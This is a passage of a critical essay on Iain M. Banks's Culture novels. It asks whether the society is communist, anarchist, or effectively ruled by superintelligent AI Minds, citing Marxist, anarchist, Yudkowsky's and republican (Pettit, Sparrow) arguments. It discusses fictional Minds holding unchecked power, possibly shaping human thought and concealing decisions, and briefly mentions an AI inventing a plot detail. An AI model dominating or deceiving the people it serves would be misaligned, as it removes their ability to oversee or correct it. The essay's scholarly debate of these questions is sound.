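The fifth feature deserves a "no" more than the second does. In Damnjanović's summary of Ollman, it rules out restrictive rules and punishment as well as a state, and the Culture fails that test on the slap-drone alone. Her own article gives further grounds for a "no", describing the Culture as "mostly governed by Minds" and as a political community willing to use violence to protect its values and identity, yet it concludes that the Culture has no formal government and no apparatus of coercion.

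She could fall back on Engels's narrower definition of a state as a force one class uses against another. A slap-drone that stops a murderer from killing again protects everyone, so by that definition the Culture looks stateless at home. It looks less stateless in *Surface Detail*, where its force for a while protects the slave-owner Veppers from Lededje, his former slave.

Scholars disagree in a similar way about Marx. *Whither the State?* quotes David Lovell's judgement that Marx's future society would be stateless only "in a superficial sense". If Lovell is right, the Culture could keep some state functions and still be what Marx had in mind, but it would not meet the fifth point as Damnjanović states it.

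The Culture fits the sixth point as far as the old divisions on Ollman's list are concerned. People's names still include family and place, but this apparently gives no one an advantage. Balveda's full name, for instance, includes the Plate where she grew up, her family and her house. The gap between a human and a Mind is much wider than any gap between human classes, but it isn't on the list because Marx had no reason to include it.

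In a tribute written days after Banks's death in 2013, the Maoist philosopher Moufawad-Paul was surer than Damnjanović, calling the Culture a classless and stateless communist society whose members had no reason to be selfish individualists. He said that whenever people asked him what communism would look like, he imagined the Culture. But he did not mention the Minds.

### Who owns a ship?

Marx thought that the way a society shares out goods follows from who owns the means of producing them. A man who owns nothing except his ability to work, he wrote, can work only if the owners of land and tools allow it, and so can live "only with their permission". Common ownership was supposed to end this dependence. In the Culture it meets a difficulty that neither Marx nor Kropotkin foresaw:

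1. Common ownership means that society as a whole owns the means of production.
2. The Culture's most powerful means of production are its great ships and the systems run by its Hubs.
3. The ships are persons, and so are many of the Hubs.
4. Nobody may own a person, and society may not either.
5. So society cannot own the ships in common, or the Hubs that are persons.

The residents of an Orbital could own its factories together and think of the Hub as their manager, because the factories are simple machines under the mountains and the Hub is a separate station that runs them. This doesn't work on a General Systems Vehicle, where the factories are part of the Mind's body and a passenger who claimed a share in them would be claiming something like a share in another person's hands.

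In Engels's terms, a GSV resembles a medieval craftsman with his own workshop. Such a craftsman usually owned his tools and therefore owned what he made with them. Factories changed this, because so many people contributed to each piece of cloth that none of them could say, "I made that; this is my product." A GSV could truthfully say this of what it makes, but unlike the craftsman, it can do as much as a large state and gives everything away.

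In *Anarchist Science Fiction*, the anarchist Iain McKay (2013) admires a speech in *The State of the Art*. The speaker, a man from the Culture, calls himself the richest man alive because he can use the wealth of a vast civilisation, and also the poorest because he owns none of it. McKay thinks Banks understood the distinction between a right to use things and a right to own them, which McKay calls the core idea of socialism. Members of a public library have a similar right to use its books, which they may borrow but not sell.

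A right of use is enough for most purposes, and few people who can borrow any book miss owning the library. But library members can usually complain to a council that controls the building and employs the staff. A GSV is the building, the staff and the collection, and no council employs it. If it refused to lend, its passengers could appeal to custom and to other ships, but they could not replace it. They still live with an owner's permission, though this owner wants nothing in return.

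Damnjanović cites the essay "In the Future, the Means of Production Will Own Themselves" only for a point about internet memes, but its title describes a GSV more precisely than "common ownership" does.

### Who could go on strike?

The one great advantage workers had over their employers in Marx's time was that the employers needed them. Kropotkin admired the London dock strike, during which half a million hungry people had to be fed, as proof of how well ordinary people organise themselves. The strikers could win because ships could not be unloaded without workers.

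Only the machines on Masaq' could hold an effective strike. Everyone would notice at once if the Hub stopped work, whereas the factories and transport lines would keep running if every human did. Humans therefore have no comparable way to put pressure on the machines.

This is awkward for Engels's theory of class. He argued that societies divided into classes because production was too low. Most people had to labour nearly all the time, so a small group with leisure took charge of government, law and science. Abundance would end the need for such a group, because everybody would have time to take part. In the Culture everybody does have time, but the division persists because the Minds are so much better at this work that they still take charge.

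The Minds are still not a ruling class in the Marxist sense, because they do not live off anyone's labour. If anything, humans live off theirs, though Banks would deny that this is exploitation, since the Minds find the work light and enjoyable. Marx's categories fit the Culture awkwardly because those who do the most important work also control the means of production, as socialists always wanted, but they are Minds rather than the human workers socialism set out to free.

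Humans come closest to workers' self-management in referendums, where they can vote on what a Hub should do. Banks wrote that they usually take turns as liaison officers, a small version of Bookchin's rotation of work, but no human takes a turn as Hub. People still disagree over wilderness, cable cars and wars, but they do not take sides according to what they own, so an election or a move to another ship can settle many of these conflicts. Neither helps humans much in a conflict with the Minds.

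### What the anarchists thought

In *A Few Notes On The Culture & Anarchism*, published on his site Human Iterations, the anarchist William Gillis (2008) listed six things that the Culture gets right and four that are not anarchist at all. In discussing what it gets right, he agreed with Banks that space makes central control difficult, and argued that anarchies are more efficient because free individuals adapt to local conditions and try out more ideas. He also thought private property becomes pointless once all individuals control the means of production for themselves, although they would still have personal possessions.

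He partly undermines that last point by complaining that people in the Culture seldom try to make complicated things for themselves and "rely entirely on the Minds". If so, they have plenty of possessions but do not individually control the means of production, so his reason for thinking property unnecessary does not apply to them.

Gillis considered the separation between humans, drones and Minds hierarchical because nobody crosses it. He found no mention of a human or drone improving itself into a Mind, and thought this absence implausible among trillions of people with almost unlimited technology. Banks does write in his essay that some people have their personalities transcribed into AIs before they die. This shows that a human can become an AI, but not a Mind, so the objection mostly stands. Whether people can move between the groups is also a fair test of equality, since a hierarchy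 that anyone can climb is easier to defend than one fixed at birth.

Another complaint was that the Culture depends on the Minds' built-in fondness for humans. Gillis did not think this fondness gave the Minds a sound moral reason to be kind, and said that the Culture's ablest citizens "have yet to kill the cop in their heads". For an anarchist, people should be good because they have thought about it freely, rather than because of an inner compulsion. Humans who have to live with Minds, however, might feel safer if the fondness remained built in.

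Gillis's last complaint was about secrecy. He saw the Culture's hostility to mind-reading as a sign that its people are too comfortable with intrigue and small cruelties, and the only character he found anarchist enough was the ship Grey Area. That choice is hard to accept, because a ship that breaks into people's minds, judges them on its own and tortures the guilty has given itself more authority than any court.

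Gillis was more persuasive about the Culture's behaviour abroad. Its agents tend to replace kings with generals and generals with presidents, as if poor societies had to pass through each stage before they were ready for freedom. He objected that people can arguably live in anarchy without advanced technology. The villages Kropotkin described partly support him, because they shared wood and pasture by need, though they still lived under states.

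McKay was warmer, calling the Culture a "communist/anarchist utopia" and recommending the books to anarchists. But he preferred Le Guin's *The Dispossessed*, whose anarchists have technology not much beyond ours and face difficult decisions. He also noticed Banks's attachment to central planning, and wrote that if planning needs hyper-intelligent computers, one might as well announce that "all we need is fairy dust".

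That is a good reason not to use the Culture as a model for an anarchist movement today. It is a weaker objection to Banks's 1994 argument for planning on Earth, which depended on the continual participation of ordinary citizens. McKay and Banks wanted much the same thing on this point, but neither explained how millions of participants would agree on what to make.

### "Hippy commies"

In 2010, Banks told Roberts that the Culture is "hippy commies with hyper-weapons", his best-known label for it. Damnjanović treats this as Banks's irreverent confirmation that the Culture is communist.

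Banks's remark is a joke at the end of his reply to the libertarians, so it is better evidence of what the Culture is not than of what it is. He used milder labels in interviews that year, such as "communitarian" and "liberalism", and he wasn't choosing between Marx and Kropotkin.

His phrase may still be more accurate than he intended. "Commies" fits the free goods and the absence of money, and "hippy" fits the individualism that led Damnjanović to answer "no" on the second of her six points. The weapons show that a society can do without property and still have plenty of force. Many of the Culture's weapons are ships, which are also citizens and can refuse to fight.

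## Anarchy, benevolent dictatorship or pets: the dispute up to 2026

Banks's joke about "hippy commies" leaves out the Minds, which critics have argued about more than anything else in the series. The political blog Lawyers, Guns & Money calls the Culture "the most radically, anarchically free society imaginable", but says that AIs govern it with a speed and complexity its human citizens could never match.

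Some readers call the Culture an anarchy. The French essay *Le vaisseau alien de Iain M. Banks* (2024), for instance, describes humans, aliens and AIs as its equal citizens. Others call it a benevolent dictatorship, meaning that the Minds serve the humans well but the humans cannot check or remove them. Still others think the humans are closer to pets, because a dictator needs subjects to work and fight for him, whereas the Minds may keep people much as people keep cats.

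### One lion too many

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of AI, thought the Culture was the fictional utopia that any other has to beat. But in *Amputation of Destiny* (2008), he argued that its Minds "usurp the role of main character". He compared them with Aslan, the talking lion in C. S. Lewis's Narnia stories. Four children fight the White Witch, but Aslan musters the army and defeats her, so the children are "just along for the ride".

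Yudkowsky asked readers to imagine the same health, wealth and freedom in a world without Minds. Anyone who would prefer that world has admitted that the Minds are a drawback. An objector might say that the wealth depends on the Minds. Yudkowsky answered that this makes them a necessary evil, "a price to be paid".

Yudkowsky thought people in the Culture lose their sense of purpose as a result. A Mind supplies whatever they want and never tells them to work out how to get it themselves. They don't become cleverer over their four centuries, though he thought they obviously ought to grow into Minds. Contact gives them good works to do, but a Mind could do these better and faster, and a civilisation whose purpose is to rescue others has no purpose left once nobody needs rescuing.

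*Excession* supports his view almost literally. Fetlińska quotes the critic David Pattie's remark that the novel's main plot is "played out over their heads", meaning those of the human characters.

One commenter on Yudkowsky's post replied that the Minds respect a handful of humans who can make the right decision every time, such as Fal 'Ngeestra in *Consider Phlebas*, but so few people do little for the trillions of others. The commenter also argued from economics that a weaker producer is still worth trading with. Suppose a Mind can make 1,000 widgets or 2,000 gadgets in a year, and a human can make one of either. The Mind gives up two gadgets for each widget it makes, while the human gives up only one, so it is worth letting the human make a widget.

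Another commenter answered that the human takes up matter that could go into a second Mind. A Mind and a human can make 501 widgets and 1,000 gadgets, while two Minds can make 1,000 widgets and 2,000 gadgets. This reply is right, because trade makes humans useful only while nothing better can replace them. The Minds must therefore keep them for some other reason.

Banks gave a better reply to the complaint that people never grow up in his 1994 essay, where he wrote that the Culture goes through fashions that last a very long time. In some ages people joined themselves closely to machines, or lived mostly in what we would call cyberspace. By the time of the stories, set between about 1300 and 2100, people have returned, "probably temporarily", to a more classical way of life. The people Yudkowsky pities may belong to a civilisation that has tried something closer to his advice and tired of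 it. Still, Banks did not mention anyone becoming a Mind, and Gillis had complained about this a few months before Yudkowsky did.

Yudkowsky's argument is more about meaning than about power. Most people on Earth play minor parts in its history, and that alone does not make them unfree. He suggested either keeping superintelligent machines out of people's way or designing people who don't mind being outshone. The second option might make people content, but their designers would have even more power over them than the Minds seem to have.

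### Marain and the drug glands

Alan Jacobs wrote in The New Atlantis in 2009 that the Culture has nothing we would call a government, and that "all power remains in the hands of the omnipotent and omnibenevolent Minds". He suggested that the Minds keep this power by overseeing the language people speak, the entertainments that occupy them and the hormones that set their moods.

Jacobs's most original argument is about language. He wrote that Minds designed Marain to shape its speakers' consciousness "in appropriate ways". Such a language could be an ideal means of control, because people without words for a grievance might never notice it. His evidence is Gurgeh, who grows callous in Azad until he speaks Marain again.

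Linguists call the idea that language shapes thought linguistic relativity, and experiments have found small effects. For example, Russian has separate basic words for light and dark blue, and Russian speakers are slightly quicker to tell two blues apart when the words for them differ. The effect on Gurgeh is far stronger, since it changes how he treats his opponents.

But Marain would be an odd means of control. It leads Gurgeh to play without a hierarchy, which a despot would be unlikely to want to teach. Its influence on him also weakens when he speaks another language for long enough. Banks wrote in the essay that not everyone in the Culture speaks Marain, and that people far beyond the Culture use it. If the language kept citizens obedient, those who don't speak it should be noticeably rebellious, but Banks gave no hint that they are.

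The argument about hormones has a similar weakness, because people in the Culture control their own drug glands. Banks stressed that they can change their mood or their sex "without resort to external technology or any form of payment", so they don't have to ask a Mind for either. In Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, by contrast, the government hands out the drug. Banks also thought that a society could learn about itself from how people used these abilities. If women had worse lives than men, more people would choose to be men, and the growing imbalance would create pressure to treat the sexes equally. If most people spent most of their time drugged, everyone would know that something was wrong with reality.

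This answers only part of Jacobs's charge. The citizens dose themselves, but a person who can dispel his anger at will may never find out what caused it. If everyone calmed themselves a little after every disappointment, the population would look just like a contented one.

Jacobs also noticed that the Minds joke about their power in the names they choose, such as Of Course I Still Love You, and he sensed force behind their gentleness. But he was too generous when he wrote that no Mind ever harms a person. In *Excession*, published thirteen years earlier, a Mind called the Grey Area tortures a man to death.

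### Rule by experts

Rumpala compared the Culture with anarchist thought in 2012 and concluded that the challenges in the novels had "in a way outdistanced" the various schools of anarchism. This conclusion makes sense because anarchists had written mostly about landlords, bosses and officials, who need other people's labour and obedience, while the Minds need neither. The anarchist call to stop obeying also means little in the Culture, where people hardly ever receive orders.

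Heath wrote more bluntly that "a benevolent technocracy of AIs" makes all the Culture's important decisions. His essay appeared in 2017, but according to In Due Course's *On Iain M. Banks*, he wrote it soon after Banks announced his fatal illness in 2013 and then had trouble publishing it.

Heath was chiefly interested in why the Culture spreads. In the past, he argued, a way of life usually spread because it helped people organise themselves. Others imitated Rome because its institutions had sustained a great empire. Once machines solve the practical problems, ways of life compete only on how contagious they are, like chain letters. The Culture is very contagious because it offers endless pleasure. It also gives bored citizens a purpose through Contact, which is largely to make other societies more like the Culture. Heath concluded that it "exists only to reproduce itself".

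Heath points out that Contact works against "carbon fascists", people who believe that only human experience has any value in itself. He also quotes Beychae, an elderly politician from outside the Culture in *Use of Weapons*, who thinks the Culture believes "every civilization should be run by its machines" and adds that fewer people want that. This is Beychae's opinion, but if he is right, the Minds are not quite disinterested when they use their power abroad, because they are helping machines like themselves to rule.

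That does not make them wrong. A country that has freed its slaves may have selfish reasons to press its neighbours to do the same, but the neighbours' slaves should still be freed. The step from recognising machines as persons to letting them run everything is harder to defend.

Banks had already contradicted Heath's larger claim in 1994, when he wrote that Contact tries not to turn other civilisations into "miniature versions of the Culture", and that the Culture doesn't encourage immigration, because this would look too much like disguised colonialism. Heath could answer that missionaries often believe they are only helping. One of Heath's readers objected more convincingly that every society tries to reproduce itself. If so, the comparison with the Borg applies to nearly every society and reveals little about the Culture in particular.

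### A population without troublemakers

Norman's 2021 book lists about twenty names that scholars have given the Culture, and Damnjanović reproduces the list. The names range from "spacefaring socialist minarchy" (a minarchy is a minimal state) to "fallible dystopia". Norman treats the Culture as both a utopia and an empire. Damnjanović thinks the Culture keeps only one function of a state, coordination, and that AIs perform it. She argues that this makes the Culture communist, but ends less confidently by asking, "can we be sure what motivates the Minds?"

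Boris the Brave answered in September 2025 with the most hostile reading so far, which he called an "oppositional reading" because it deliberately goes against the author's intention. His main evidence is that the Culture's people are suspiciously alike. Gurgeh counts as an oddity there, though Earth has plenty of people like him, and when the Culture needs a ruthless man it has to hire an outsider. He argues that such a large population should vary far more. He puts it at five orders of magnitude above Earth's, when it is nearly 4,000 times as large, but that is still enough for his point. He concludes that somebody must be controlling what people are like, probably by altering their genes.

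Boris the Brave finds the birth rate even more suspicious. If one citizen in a billion, or 30,000 people, had ten children each and raised them to do the same, their descendants would match the Culture's whole population of 30 trillion after nine generations. At fifty years per generation, this would take 450 years, and the Culture has existed for nine thousand. He infers that the Minds must be stopping such people, openly or in secret.

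Readers of Heath's essay had already argued about this. One predicted that large families would eventually take over, as he expected the Amish to do on Earth. Another replied that this would happen only if the children also had large families, and that in the Culture they could easily give up the habit. A cult might prevent that by isolating its children. But the Culture treats denying a child an education as maltreatment, so people close to the family could openly step in to stop the cult.

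The Culture also has its megalomaniacs and misfits, so it is less uniform than Boris the Brave suggests. He rules out explanations based on what a story needs, which makes the exercise more fun but the conclusion less reliable. If nothing interesting seems to happen inside the Culture, that may be because Banks set his plots at its edges, not because the Minds prevent it.

Evidence this scattered is also hard to remember accurately. Boris the Brave originally mentioned a ship that Banks never invented. When a reader asked about it, he said an AI had made it up when he was refreshing his memory of the plot of *Excession*, and he deleted the line.

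His best argument is that Special Circumstances is a sham. Minds could build artificial agents better than any human in the novels, so they don't need Gurgeh or Sma, and may use humans to make humans feel important. Yudkowsky had said much the same about Contact seventeen years earlier. The two critics approached the books very differently, which makes their agreement more persuasive.

### What billionaires see in it

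Boucher and McAvan warned in 2026 that the novels "normalise a post-political order" for readers, in which superintelligent systems govern on everyone's behalf and nobody has to argue about power. That describes the humans' position better than the Minds', since the Minds in *Excession* conspire, form factions and denounce one another.

Elon Musk called himself "a utopian anarchist of the kind best described by Iain Banks" in 2018. In November 2025 he told an investment forum in Washington that money would eventually become irrelevant, and cited the Culture novels as an example. Boucher and McAvan argue that admirers like Musk miss Banks's irony and treat stories about manipulative superior minds as permission to manipulate. A simpler objection is that Musk owns a large share of the companies he expects to make money obsolete, while nobody in the Culture owns the ships.

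### Passengers, pets or parasites?

Banks would not have accepted the dystopian reading. When CNN asked whether he would like to live in the Culture, he called it "my secular heaven". In the essay, he described machines that carry out what citizens have voted for, and bodies that change when their owners wish. But the same essay also contains his line about passengers, pets and parasites.

Critics sometimes read the phrase too broadly. It applies to starships, while most people live on Orbitals. It also includes drones, so it separates the Minds from everybody else rather than ranking machines above living creatures.

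The words "parasite", "pet" and "passenger" each fit in a different way. Like parasites, the people on board live off the ship and do nothing it needs. Like pets, they give it company. Unlike pets, they can change ships, as passengers can, and they can call a vote or say what they think of the arrangement. Boris the Brave leaves out these differences when he says that humans are closer to pets than to independent agents. But unlike passengers on Earth, they have no contract, and no captain who must answer to a company and a court.

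### Four tests

Labels will not settle who rules the Culture. It is more useful to ask what humans can do about a Mind they disagree with.

| Can humans... | Evidence that they can | Evidence that they cannot |
|---|---|---|
| overrule a Mind? | The Hub of Masaq' accepted the vote on the cable cars | Arrogant ships may only pretend to listen, and nobody consulted the public over the war in *Excession* |
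| find out what it does? | Everyone can use the information network, and the Culture admitted its part in the Chelgrian war | A ship lied about the Excession, and Gurgeh never learned who had trapped him |
| leave it? | People move freely between ships and Orbitals | Anyone who leaves the Culture altogether loses its technology, and Contact may interfere |
| replace it? | Anyone may propose a ballot on any issue | The Hub of Masaq' chose its own successor, and a ship's Mind cannot be voted out of its own body |

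The Hub of Masaq' did what the voters wanted, but they could not have forced it to. British monarchs are in a slightly similar position. They can in theory refuse to approve a law, but none has done so since 1708, and everyone relies on that custom, so custom can limit power. But Parliament also controls the money and the army, so a monarch who broke the custom would soon face consequences. If a Hub ignored a vote, the voters could only complain, leave, or hope that other Minds took their side.

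Finding out is harder, partly because some Minds keep secrets. Boucher and McAvan quote a passage of *Consider Phlebas* in which Special Circumstances has an air of secrecy "in a society that virtually worshipped openness". Even complete openness might not help much. If a Mind published one second's worth of its thoughts, no human would live long enough to read them all. Humans would need another Mind to tell them which thoughts mattered, and would have to trust that Mind instead.

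Of the options open to humans, leaving is the easiest and replacing a Mind seems to be the hardest. The Culture redesigns, demotes or exiles faulty AIs, so somebody can evidently remove a Mind from its position. Boris the Brave, citing *Excession*, adds that the Culture destroys the rare Minds that go completely rogue, but only other Minds would have the strength to do that. Citizens may hold a ballot on anything, so they could presumably vote on dismissing their Hub, but none of the novels shows them trying.

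Minds do much better than humans on all these tests. They can investigate one another, refuse one another's advice, leave with everything they own and, if necessary, fight. The Culture looks rather like a republic of Minds in which humans are very well-protected residents.

### The kind master

Whether that is good enough depends on what freedom means. On one common view, a person is free if nobody interferes with him, and by that standard the Culture's humans may be the freest people in fiction. Philip Pettit, the best known republican philosopher today (the term has nothing to do with the American party), instead defines freedom as non-domination. One person dominates another if he can interfere in the other's choices whenever he likes and the other has no control over this power.

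The usual example is a slave with a gentle master. The master never beats him, lets him come and go, and may be abroad for years. Nobody interferes with the slave, but he is still dominated, because he does everything by permission and the master could change his mind tomorrow. By contrast, a law can interfere with people without dominating them if they have enough control over those who make it.

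The philosopher Robert Sparrow applied this idea to machines in *Friendly AI Will Still Be Our Master* (2023). He started from a remark by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky that, if we are lucky, computers might decide to keep us as pets. Many people who fear superintelligent AI hope to make it friendly, but Sparrow argued that this would not be enough, because a machine that could overrule us whenever it chose would dominate us even if it never did so. He was writing about real AI, but his argument fits the Minds well, since they are about as friendly as anyone could ask.

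By this standard, the Culture's humans are not fully free. The Hub of Masaq' accepts their votes because it thinks it should, and they have no means of their own to remove it.

Pettit also offers a test of freedom, which is whether people can look one another in the eye without fear or deference. The Culture's humans pass it surprisingly easily. The subjects of a powerful master usually learn to flatter him and watch his moods, but in *Excession* Dajeil refuses what the Sleeper Service wants of her, and people in the Culture tell Minds to stop listening without worrying about the consequences. Either they know they are safe, or it has never occurred to them that they might not be. A republican would reply that a slave whose family had served gentle masters for nine thousand years might behave the same way.

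Some philosophers object that only the risk of interference matters. If a Mind had a one-in-a-billion chance of mistreating a given citizen during his life, it would wrong a smaller share of its people than even a good elected government, which sometimes jails the innocent. Someone choosing where to live would be sensible to prefer the Mind. This is a strong argument that people would be better off under the Mind, but it does not show that they would be in charge of their own society.

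### Many Minds and an open door

A defender of the Culture can also deny that the Minds are masters. Being much cleverer than someone does not mean dominating them. A patient may understand nothing of what her surgeon does, but she can choose another surgeon, and other surgeons can tell her if the first one is careless. She depends on surgeons in general without being in the power of any one of them. Likewise, the Culture has many Minds, which care about their reputations and criticise one another freely, and its people can move whenever they like.

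Being able to move to another ship protects people very well against a bad Mind. If one Mind in a thousand treats its passengers badly, the chance of getting three bad ones in a row is one in a billion.

But that figure is based on the assumption that each Mind behaves independently of the others. Minds design one another, share most of their values and talk constantly. If they all agreed that humans should not hear about some danger, or should not have warships of their own, a passenger could change ships a hundred times and find the same policy on each. He could leave a cruel Mind, but he would still live under another Mind. To escape their shared judgement, he would have to live on a ship with no AI, and Contact might still follow him.

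So the number of Minds and the freedom to leave protect humans better from the worst Minds than from the shared opinions of the good ones. States on Earth deal with a similar problem by dividing power among a parliament, courts and an army, all made up of people who must themselves live under the law. Humans in the Culture have no such share in what the Minds do. A Hub could easily offer to stand for re-election every fifty years, but if it lost and refused to go, the voters would have to ask another Mind to remove it.
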